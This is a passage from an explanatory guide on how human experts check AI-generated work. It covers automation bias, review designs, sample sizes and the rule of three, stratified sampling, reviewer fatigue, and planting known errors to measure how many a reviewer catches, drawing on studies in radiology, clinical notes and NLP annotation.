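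*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) cites earlier research in which label suggestions from software increased agreement between the people using it. The paper's preregistered experiment, with 410 crowdworkers, shows how suggestions can inflate a model's score. The workers matched quotes from community conversations to a list of themes. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Workers who saw a model's suggestions often took them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. The model then scored higher against these labels than against those from unaided workers.

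The workers felt more confident with suggestions, but they were no faster. On the main set of 200 quotes, about health and vaccination in New York, they averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 seconds when the interface highlighted GPT-4's suggestions in advance. The second figure may include time spent on an extra question about the suggestions' quality.

The four policy experts showed a similar pattern when they assigned topics to a second set of interviews, though crowdworkers may be easier to sway than specialists. The experts chose 44.0% of the model's topics when working unaided and 71.4% when they could see its assignments. They also worked faster when they could see the assignments, at 225 words a minute compared with 96. Some of that extra speed probably came from reading less closely, though the study can't show how much.

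#### Editing a draft

A model's draft can also influence what experts write in free text. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* used questions from 100 simulated cancer patients. The replies physicians wrote themselves differed significantly in content from both GPT-4's drafts and the replies physicians wrote with the drafts' help. The researchers took this as evidence of anchoring. Keeping much of a draft can be harmless or even useful, since it may include advice that a busy physician would not have typed. But 7.7% of the drafts would have posed a safety risk if sent unedited. The model's errors tended to concern the urgency of a situation more than medical facts, so a physician who only checked the facts could miss them.

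The method of correction also matters. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing a model's draft or telling the model what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than editing by hand but was less precise and introduced errors. An expert who asks a model to fix row 312 of the incident table should therefore check the new entry and confirm that the neighbouring rows haven't changed.

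The evidence from working clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some physicians had a chatbot's support. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing their notes from those of physicians without the chatbot. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the physicians would have noticed a wrong assessment.

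### When experts do better with the answer

AI can mislead experts when it is wrong and still improve their work overall. Sánchez's strongest example is MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to AI-supported reading or the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 for standard reading, with 44% less reading work. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), so readers did not miss more cancers with AI support.

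The reason is that following a good model is usually right. Suppose an expert who filled in the incident table alone would get 10% of the causes wrong. Correcting the model's version left 3.25% wrong, so the team gets a more accurate table by showing the expert the model's answers, even though the expert misses most of the errors. If the expert still catches 35% of the errors, showing the answers remains better until the model gets about 15% of the rows wrong.

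Experts can also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five professional societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), fifty physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those without, while the model alone scored 92%. Some physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but as Sánchez notes, the trial did not test this, and clumsy prompting could also explain the result.

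A later trial found a much larger benefit. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, all the physicians had been trained to use language models, and those who could consult one scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those who could not. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it. The training may have helped, but these physicians also scored far lower unaided than those in the earlier trial, which left more room for improvement.

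### Warnings, training and explanations

Warnings seem to do little to help experts reject a model's answer only when it is wrong. Requarth describes an experiment in which people wrote essays on contentious issues using biased autocomplete. Their opinions shifted in the direction of the bias, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented this. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

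Disguising the source of the advice is unlikely to help either. Sánchez reports an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or a human expert.

The evidence on training is incomplete. All 44 physicians in the trial with deliberate errors had taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output, and the wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. But the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented a larger loss.

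General skill does not reliably protect against automation bias. Roy and colleagues cite an analysis of older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the sensitivity of the least discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered that of the six most discriminating by 14.5 points. Strong readers have more to lose by deferring to a mediocre second opinion that may help weaker ones.

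Explanations have worked better, though not consistently. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues asked six radiologists to read 200 mammograms and shifted 30% of an AI system's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw a wrong recommendation before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). With a heatmap that highlighted the areas behind the recommendation, they did so in 32 (17.8%). The heatmap session came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* adds that half of the images showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening.

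*Cognitive reshaping*, by contrast, cites recent data that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Sánchez suggests a possible explanation for both results. A reader can check a highlighted area by looking at it, but checking a fluent argument for a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. On this view, a model that quotes a sentence from the incident report would help the expert more than one that writes a paragraph defending "operator error". But a quotation can also mislead if it describes the flooded room and leaves out the software update.

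### Three ways to arrange the review

Since no warning or course reliably removes the influence of a visible answer, the team has to control when the expert sees it.

| What the expert does | Main cost | What the team can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the model's answer and corrects it | Some errors that the expert would have noticed alone | An expert read these items and corrected the errors they noticed |
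| Judges first, then sees the model's answer | Almost as much work as doing the task by hand | The expert and the model independently agreed on a stated share of items |
| Chooses between unlabelled answers | A second set of answers to compare | Experts preferred one source to the other on a stated share of items |

#### Correcting a visible answer

This is the usual arrangement, and for a good model it may produce the most accurate table, but it is a poor way to measure the model's accuracy. The expert who corrected 35 of the 2,000 incident rows left 98.25% of the model's entries unchanged, and a team could easily report that figure as the model's accuracy when the true figure is 95%.

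#### Judging first

Kulyabin, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *User eXperience Perception Insights Dataset (UXPID)*, used this design to check part of GPT-4.1's analysis of 7,130 discussion threads from a forum about industrial equipment. Three experts assessed 32 of the threads before seeing the model's results. Each thread had 20 fields, such as the severity of the problem and the mood of the discussion, giving 640 outputs to compare. The experts agreed exactly with the model on 73%, disagreed slightly on 14% and disagreed clearly on 13%.

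Because the experts formed their views first, the model's answers could not have created this agreement. But the figures may not apply to the other threads, because the team chose the 32 deliberately to cover a range of products and topics and, in three rounds, revised its instructions to the model and scored the same threads again. Clear disagreements were concentrated in certain fields, including whether a thread's problem had been solved. For counting unsolved problems, agreement on that field matters more than the overall average.

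When experts judge before seeing the model's answer, it can't influence their first judgement, but it can still change their final one. Pesapane and colleagues showed radiologists some of the AI's recommendations only after a first reading. Radiologists then changed a correct reading to match a wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%), almost as often as they followed wrong recommendations shown from the start. A team measuring agreement therefore has to save the first judgement before it reveals the model's answer, and use that version in the calculation.

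Seeing the model's answer after making a first judgement can still improve an expert's work. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), ten trainee radiologists made 2,230 readings without AI, then reconsidered them with it. They changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings, and their sensitivity to suspicious cases, judged against an expert consensus, rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. A team can use the saved first judgements to measure the model and the revised ones to improve the artifact. If the expert and the model still disagree, a colleague who has seen neither answer can decide.

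Experts should record their first view of the conclusion as well as of the individual labels. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes trainees who saw wrong risk estimates for breast images. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, the trainees still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. Similarly, an expert might confirm every percentage in an analysis and then accept the model's claim that software is becoming less reliable.

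#### Comparing unlabelled answers

When a team already has a second set of answers, perhaps from earlier human work, it can show the expert both sets without saying which came from the model. The expert then has no single answer to defer to and can't favour the human or the machine, unless the style reveals the source.

Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, tried this with messages from people seeking help from a therapist, labelled with patterns of biased thinking such as "overgeneralisation". They randomly selected 101 messages where GPT-4's labels differed from the existing human ones. Three psychology experts saw both labels in random order and could choose either, both, neither or a partial match.

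Each expert chose the model's labels about as often as the human ones. Agreement among the three experts was only 0.20, where chance alone would give 0. One expert rejected both labels in 45% of cases, while the other two did so in 5% and 9%. The paper concluded that the comparison could not settle which labels were better. Many of the messages described events and feelings without saying what the writer had thought about them, and a therapist would normally ask about those thoughts before naming a distortion.

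The sample contained only disputed messages, so an even split like this does not mean that half of the model's labels are wrong. It gives no information about messages where the model and the earlier annotators agreed, possibly on the same mistake. To estimate the error rate for the whole dataset, a team has to include undisputed items and let the expert judge them without seeing either label.

#### Combining the designs

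A team can hide the model's answers on a random subset of rows and show them on the rest. Suppose the expert judges the hidden subset of the incident table first, a colleague settles the disagreements, and 5% of the model's entries in that subset turn out to be wrong. On the visible rows, the same expert changes only 1.75% of the entries. If both sets of rows are equally difficult and the subset is large enough to rule out chance, the gap suggests that the expert accepts errors when the answer is visible. The team would then have reason to recheck the visible rows before anyone signs the table.

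## Deciding how many items to check and how long to spend on each

The expert reviewing the incident table may not have time to open all 2,000 reports. By checking a random sample, the expert can estimate roughly how many rows are wrong, but can correct only the errors in that sample. Suppose for now that the expert judges every sampled row correctly. If the expert misses some errors, the estimate will be too low.

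### The rule of three

The expert checks 300 random rows against their reports and finds no errors. The table may still contain errors that the sample missed by chance, but a sample of this size would rarely miss all of them if there were many.

If a share *p* of the rows is wrong, each sampled row is correct with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* sampled rows are correct is therefore (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5%, the usual cut-off for 95% confidence, gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

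- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *p* is about 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 sampled rows contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/300, or 1%, which is 20 wrong rows in the incident table. If the error rate were higher than that, fewer than 5% of such samples would contain no errors.

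The limit rises quickly once the expert finds errors:

| Rows checked | Limit with no errors found | Limit with one error | Limit with two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

In a large table, the limit depends on the number of rows checked and hardly at all on the percentage. Checking 5% of a 2,000-row table means checking 100 rows, which gives a limit of 3%, while checking 5% of a 100,000-row table means checking 5,000 rows, which gives a limit of 0.06%. A team should therefore decide what error rate it needs to rule out and use that to calculate how many rows to check.

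Sampling saves little work when errors are very rare. If 0.1% of the 2,000 rows in the incident table are wrong, there are two wrong rows. To be 95% sure of finding at least one of them, the expert would have to check about 1,550 rows, and might as well check them all.

### Errors that come in groups

Model errors often share a cause. For *X-Coder* (2026), a project that trains models on machine-made programming tasks, people audited 150 random tasks and found that 19 (12.7%) had tests with wrong expected answers. Of the wrong answers, 94% were empty because their tasks had no standard format for input and output.

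This kind of clustering does not affect the 1% limit as long as the expert picks rows one at a time at random. But the limit applies only to the table as a whole. Suppose the model assigned "sabotage" to ten incidents and was wrong every time. Ten rows are only 0.5% of the table, so the table can meet a 1% limit even if every entry in that category is wrong. Each of the ten has an 85% chance of being left out of a sample of 300, and the chance that all ten are left out is about 0.85¹⁰, or 20%. In that case, the sample would contain none of these errors, and a researcher studying sabotage would be working entirely from wrong entries.

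The limit doesn't hold if the expert picks rows in groups. Suppose the model processed the reports in 200 batches of ten and got every row wrong in two batches, leaving 20 wrong rows in the table. A sample of 300 separate rows would miss all 20 only about 4% of the time. An expert who checks 30 whole batches because it's easier also reads 300 rows, but would miss both bad batches 72% of the time.

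Clustering also helps, because one error can lead to the rest. An expert who finds one false case of sabotage should open the other nine. The *X-Coder* team similarly wrote a filter to reject tests with empty answers. Judging by the original sample, fewer than 1% of the remaining tasks would have wrong expected answers if the filter removed every such case. After such a repair, a team should draw a new sample before quoting an error rate, because it designed the repair around the errors in the old one.

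### Small groups and important rows

In stratified sampling, the expert divides the table into groups (strata) and draws a separate random sample from each. This guarantees that the expert checks some items from even the small groups.

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers, would prefer a worse answer because of an irrelevant feature, such as length or a confident tone. They also trained judges to ignore such features. Models rewrote answers to add these features, and two doctoral students checked 100 rewrites from each of two data pipelines, spread over seven features. In the pipeline that produced the training data, 87% of the checked rewrites contained the intended feature overall, but the figure was 100% for flattery and only 71% for concrete detail.

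The groups were small, however, with between 12 and 16 rewrites each. The 71% is 10 out of 14, which is consistent with a true rate from about 45% to 88%. Even 12 correct rewrites out of 12 would be consistent with an error rate as high as 22%. A small stratified sample can therefore help identify a weak group, but it can't certify the strong ones. To show that each of ten causes in the incident table had an error rate below 5%, the expert would need to check about 60 rows per cause, or 600 in total, and find no errors. If a cause has only ten rows, the expert should check them all.

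Combining the groups' error rates into one figure requires weighting each rate by the size of its group. Suppose 100 of the incident reports were poor scans. The expert checks all 100 and finds 30 errors, then checks 200 of the other 1,900 and finds 4. Dividing 34 errors by 300 rows gives 11.3%, which is far too high because poor scans are overrepresented in the sample. The 4 errors in 200 rows suggest about 38 in the 1,900. Adding the 30 from the poor scans gives about 68 errors in the whole table, or 3.4%.

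The choice of groups also affects which errors the expert finds. Grouping rows by the cause the model assigned would expose ten reports wrongly labelled "sabotage", but it would leave ten real cases of sabotage that the model labelled "operator error" scattered among hundreds of other rows. The expert has a better chance of finding those cases by grouping the rows by something the model did not decide, such as the agency, year or format of the report.

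#### Sampling by consequence

In the study of doctoral admissions, a wrong match for a subject name with thousands of applicants would distort the results far more than one for a name with a single applicant. A reviewer could therefore select names with probability proportional to the number of applications that use them. The sample would then estimate the share of applications with a wrong match, which matters more to the study than the share of names matched wrongly.

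The most common errors are not always the most important. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. It cites findings that 1.47% of note sentences contained invented content and 3.45% of transcript sentences were omitted from the note. But 44% of the inventions could have caused major harm, compared with 16.7% of the omissions, so serious cases of each kind were about equally common, at roughly 0.6% of sentences. A reviewer who concentrated on omissions because they were more common would neglect about half of the serious errors.

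For the incident table, an expert with time for 300 rows could check all ten "sabotage" rows, all 40 rows about fatal accidents, and 250 random rows from the remaining 1,950. If every checked row is correct, the limit for the whole table is about 1.2% instead of 1%, but the expert knows that the sabotage and fatal-accident rows contain no errors.

A team can also direct its reviewers to the items most likely to be wrong. This finds more errors per hour but gives a distorted picture of the full set. *Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether AI models can find a flaw deliberately put into a research design. People with graduate-level training in machine learning reviewed a sample of the items, giving priority to those that the strongest models had failed. *Tampered ML* points out that difficult items are overrepresented in this sample, so the percentage of valid items in it probably understates the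 quality of the full set. The study of heart-disease guidelines also oversampled disputed claims, but it avoided this problem by weighting its results.

### What researchers check in practice

Samples of around 5% are common, but they differ greatly in what they cover. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, tested whether AI models give different advice to people with different Chilean names. AI judges scored the advice, and human raters checked a random 5% sample of the answers from GPT-4o mini, one of three models in the study. The sample was stratified by topic and by the trait that the name suggested. Each of the 198 sampled answers received three ratings, and four of the five raters had co-written the paper. The judges' scores moderately matched the average human rating, with correlations of 0.56 for how technical an answer was and 0.42 for how helpful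 it was (1 would be perfect). Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish whether the judges were reliable on the other two models.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a hospital pilot in which physicians assessed 356 of the 7,545 notes that an AI system had drafted for them. Nineteen of the assessed drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. At that rate, the pilot would have produced about 400 such drafts, with a range of about 260 to 620 from sampling error alone. The assessed notes were also not a random sample. The 31 physicians had volunteered for the pilot, and each was supposed to assess 20 notes over two days. Despite regular reminders, most assessed fewer, with a median of 11. If busy physicians skipped the long or complicated notes, the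 true rate could be higher.

Other teams have checked more items, or all of them. For *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (2025), researchers checked 500 random entries out of about 15,310. Finding no errors in a sample that size would put the error rate below 0.6%, or about 92 entries in the full dataset. For *TaxPraBen* (2026), a test of models on Chinese tax practice, a team of 50 students reviewed and corrected all the model-assisted data that lacked a definitive answer. Those with tax expertise did the labelling, and computer science specialists spot-checked random samples of their work.

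A sample can also come from too narrow a pool. Sharma and colleagues gave psychology experts 101 messages, about 4% of their dataset, with both common and rare labels. But they drew these only from the messages that the model had labelled consistently across repeated attempts, about 32% of the dataset. Messages it labelled inconsistently could not be selected, although they may have needed checking most.

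#### What papers report about their checks

Surveys of published papers suggest that researchers seldom calculate how many items to check. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from language-technology conferences in which people had evaluated long texts written by models. Samples ranged from 10 to 23,040 items, with a median of 170. None of the papers used a power analysis to calculate the sample size needed to detect an effect of a given size, and 15% did not state their sample size. If all 170 items in a median-sized sample were correct, the true error rate could still be 1.8%, and with 10 items it could be 26%.

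*Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) found similar problems in eight leading journals. It identified 27 papers that used a language model to measure a social concept, such as whether a post was offensive. The papers reported no validation for 8 of their 50 measurement tasks. One study used a model to label headlines for four concepts but validated only the labels for the concept most central to its argument.

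Desai and colleagues also mention a check of 50 posts out of 68,000. Even if the model had labelled all 50 correctly, as many as 3,900 of the other posts could have been wrong. If a category made up 1% of the posts, the sample had a 60% chance of missing it entirely.

Reports of a check also tend to say more about how much was checked than how well. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 human labelling tasks from 1,603 papers. The papers frequently stated how many items people had labelled and how expert the labellers were, but often omitted the labellers' training, how far they agreed and how the team settled disagreements. These omissions were especially common when people were evaluating a model's output.

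Researchers give even less attention to how errors affect later conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 papers on using language models to label data for social research. Many recommended the practice without rigorous validation, and only four warned that wrong labels could change a study's statistical conclusions.

### How long to spend on each row

Checking the whole incident table takes about 27 hours at 48 seconds a row and under 6 hours at 10 seconds a row. Ten seconds is probably enough to read an entry and decide whether it sounds plausible, but not to open the report and find the relevant passage.

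In just under 6 hours, an expert could glance at all 2,000 rows or examine 417 rows for 48 seconds each. If 100 rows are wrong, the 417 will contain about 21 of them, so glancing at every row would remove more errors as long as the expert caught more than 21% of them. But the team would not know how many errors remained. From the careful sample, they could estimate that about 5% of the rows were wrong, which is enough to decide whether the table needs a full review or the model needs better instructions.

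#### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a laboratory version of baggage screening. Participants missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in 100 did. One explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner, and that they also come to expect nothing and need stronger evidence before reporting a target.

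Checking a table differs from scanning an image, so these percentages may not carry over. The effect is still a reason to expect reviewers to catch a smaller share of errors in real reviews than in experiments where errors are common, such as the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues.

The effect also means a better model can make review less productive. Suppose a new model reduces the wrong rows in the incident table from 100 to 20, and the expert's sensitivity falls from 35% to 20% because errors are rarer. After review, 16 wrong rows remain instead of 65, but the expert has spent 27 hours on four corrections. That is nearly 7 hours per correction, compared with about 46 minutes with the old model. The expert's time may be better spent on a sample and on the rows where an error would do the most damage.

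Fatigue may lower sensitivity further, because people who watch for rare signals tend to detect fewer of them as a session goes on. Breaks should help an expert checking a table, but 27 hours is still most of a working week. If the rows are shuffled, the ones the expert checks while tired at least won't all come from the same category.

A team can record how long the expert spends on each row and look for sudden changes in pace, but it has to define what it is timing. The physicians in the hospital pilot took a median of 38 seconds to enter their assessment of a note in an online form, and it would be a mistake to quote that as the time needed to review a note.

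A rise in the share of notes left unchanged is another possible warning sign. Taylor and colleagues recommend monitoring this share because a rise could mean that physicians are paying less attention. In their editing data for 960 notes, physicians left 143 (14.9%) completely unchanged, and individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average. An unchanged note does not prove that the physician was careless, since 68% of the notes in the quality assessment had no reported problems.

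#### A review that removed most serious errors

Human review can work very well in the right conditions. O'Kane and colleagues report that it reduced clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed medical notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures match a 2018 JAMA Network Open study of 217 dictated notes, which measured the percentage of notes containing such errors. If O'Kane and colleagues' figures measure the same thing, review removed the significant errors from nearly 90% of the affected notes.

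Several conditions favoured the reviewers in the 2018 study. Errors were frequent, at about seven per 100 words in the raw transcripts, so the low-prevalence effect would hardly have applied. Professional transcriptionists corrected each note before the physician signed it. The physicians had dictated the notes and could compare the text with what they remembered saying. By contrast, the expert with the incident table works alone, looks for errors that occur in one row out of 20, and has no memory of the incidents.

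O'Kane and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that pace, editing the 7,545 notes in the hospital pilot would have taken about 566 hours, or 18 hours per physician over two months.

### More output for the same reviewers

As models produce more, it becomes harder to set aside enough time for review. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company's agents produce more than three days of research output for each human day. If three days means 24 working hours, a researcher who spent two hours a day on review would have 5 minutes for each hour of output.

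Scientific publishing is under similar pressure. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. In October it limited each submitter to two papers a month and called the limit a stopgap.

arXiv had already moved some of the checking elsewhere. The Decoder reports that it lacks the resources for in-depth quality checks and relies on outside peer review to filter review articles and position papers. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), arXiv also introduced a one-year ban for authors when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. An invented reference can provide such evidence, and a moderator can find one quickly. A real number taken from the wrong experiment is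 much harder to detect, so a rule of this kind mainly deters the errors that are cheapest to find.

Another way to handle a large number of items is to have models check them. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025. The share that used AI judges rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period. Only 16% of the 2025 papers compared an AI judge's results with human evaluation.

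A team that keeps human reviewers has to choose between checking fewer items and checking each one faster. Suppose the incident project grows from one table a month to five, and the expert still has 27 hours. Reading all 10,000 rows would leave less than 10 seconds for each. If the expert instead checks 400 random rows from each table at 48 seconds a row, finding no errors in a table's sample indicates that its error rate is below 0.75%. Errors outside the samples remain in the tables, so sampling works only if the model's output is good enough to use without a full review.

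## Planting known errors to measure the reviewer

A clean sample of 300 rows puts the error rate below 1% only if the expert would have noticed any errors among them. A team can test this by planting errors in the table. If the expert marks 14 of 20, the estimated sensitivity is 70%.

### Building the test

The planted errors should represent the kinds of mistake that would mislead someone using the table. In the incident table, there are at least four:

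| Kind of error | Example to plant | How the expert could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong source | A cause that belongs to the next report in the file | Compare the row with its own report |
| Misreading | "Software fault" where the report blames faulty wiring | Read the passage about the cause |
| Broken definition | "Operator error" for the flooded pump room | Apply the project's definition of a cause |
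| Omission | A report with no row in the table | Search the original collection |

The best planted errors imitate mistakes the model has made. Errors invented from scratch may look odd beside the neighbouring rows, or may be mistakes no model would make. If 5% of the rows are wrong, a careful check of 300 rows should find about 15 real errors to imitate.

A second specialist should confirm that each planted entry is wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), an experiment on AI ratings of teaching videos, Dong, Lin and Lee altered 34 ratings but had to discard 8, either because experts had no clear consensus on the right rating or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. Similarly, changing "operator error" to "inadequate training" in the incident table might create an entry that a reasonable expert would accept.

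The expert should also encounter errors about as often as in ordinary work, because people searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare. Planting twenty errors in the incident table would raise the share of wrong rows from 5% to 6%, but planting a hundred would raise it to 10%, which might make the expert more alert than usual.

Someone other than the expert keeps the key, a file that lists each altered row with its original entry, its false entry and the kind of error. Before the review starts, that person writes down what will count as catching an error. An expert who changes the planted "operator error" to "inadequate training" has noticed a problem but left the row wrong. Whether that counts as a success depends on what the team wants to measure. If the team decides after seeing the results, it could pick the more flattering answer, so the key and the scoring rule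 should stay sealed until the review is over.

#### Scoring catches and false alarms

Suppose a new expert, more careful than the one who caught 35 errors, reviews the table with 20 planted errors in it. This expert flags 14 of the planted errors and 89 other rows. A colleague checks those 89 rows against the source reports and finds that the model got 70 wrong and 19 right. The table with the planted errors had 1,880 correct rows, so the false-alarm rate is 19 of 1,880, or about 1%. Without the colleague's check, the team might have counted all 89 as false alarms.

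The team needs both rates because sensitivity alone is easy to inflate. An expert who flagged every row would catch all 20 planted errors.

#### Removing the planted errors

The team has to remove every planted error before release, including those the expert missed. A program can compare the final table with the key and restore the original entries. But the expert never saw those entries, so the restored rows have not been reviewed. The team can send them to the expert afterwards, or plant errors only in rows that a specialist has already confirmed.

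Any totals or charts the team made from the altered table will also be wrong. The team can avoid most of this trouble by keeping the planted errors in a separate copy and transferring only the expert's corrections to the main table.

### How many errors to plant

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. If an expert catches a share *p* of *n* planted errors, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 14 out of 20, this is √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 0.10. Going two standard errors either way gives a range of about 50% to 90%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 48% to 85%. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the expert misses half of the errors or one in seven.

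| Planted errors caught | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% |
| 35 of 50 | 56% to 81% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |
| 280 of 400 | 65% to 74% |

Halving the width of the interval requires about four times as many planted errors. A single table can't hold that many at a realistic rate, but a team that produces a table every month could plant 20 in each and have 100 after five months. Pooling the months works if the expert's performance stays roughly constant. The monthly results may reveal a large decline, but a drop from 14 catches to 11 could easily be chance.

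### Faulty replies to patients

Physicians who approve AI-drafted messages do much the same job as an expert checking a table row by row. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues with 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area. In a simulation, the physicians reviewed and edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages before sending them. Four of the drafts contained errors.

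Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four flawed drafts. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

On average, the physicians missed the errors in about two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 physicians (65%) missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft without any edits, so at least a fifth edited each draft and still missed its error. A team that treats edits as evidence of careful reading would be wrong about those physicians.

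In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use, so their own impressions would not have revealed the problem.

The experiment used only four faulty drafts, so it gives only a rough estimate of how often physicians miss such errors. The physicians may have been less careful because no real patient was waiting for an answer. On the other hand, 22% of the drafts were faulty, and the physicians might have missed a larger share of the errors if they had been rarer.

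### Misspelt, misplaced and misunderstood figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether people find some kinds of error more easily than others. They asked 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through an online platform, to check greenhouse-gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report and a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. Participants had to say whether the figure was correct for a given year and "scope", a category of emissions such as those from purchased electricity.

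The researchers had in fact prepared the figures by hand. They based the errors on mistakes language models had made in an earlier project on the same kind of reports, where experts had already established the right answers. Each participant checked ten tables, but only the last seven counted towards the results. Four of those seven came with a wrong figure.

Participants caught 82% of misspelt values, such as numbers with confused digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell, which belonged to another year or scope. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the project's rules, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company. A participant who only looked for the number in the right row and column could easily accept such an error.

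False alarms also varied by item. One figure, for the company BlackBerry, was correct, but recognising this required knowing the difference between two methods of calculating emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

With thousands of participants, these percentages are precise for the tables in the experiment. They are much less certain as estimates for each kind of error, because ten tables can include only a few examples of each. A different error involving the rules might have been far easier to spot. A team that asks ten experts to review the same 20 planted errors faces the same limit, because it gets 200 judgements about only 20 errors.

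The participants spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds), so a long pause on a row is poor evidence that a reviewer has noticed an error.

#### Corrections, pay and attitudes to AI

Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. Beck and colleagues emphasise in their abstract that this requirement made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. But these participants also raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. Accuracy did not differ in the regression analysis, which adjusted for participants' characteristics.

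But overall accuracy is a poor guide when errors are rare. Someone who approved every row of the incident table would be right 95% of the time and catch no errors. For a team that mainly wants to find errors, the increase in missed errors matters more than a small gain in accuracy. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the entries and another correct those it flags, so that nobody saves effort by approving a row.

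Half of the participants could earn an extra £0.75, on top of £1.95, by finishing in the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no clear difference, perhaps because it was small or because participants were already trying their best. It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, although three examples may be too few to create the trust that builds up over weeks of good output.

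Attitudes to AI were more clearly associated with performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation. Those with more negative views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures, a result the abstract omits. The researchers did not assign people's attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may explain these differences. Still, Beck and colleagues warn that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people do, may overlook errors when they check their own systems.

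### Doubting the model without changing one's mind

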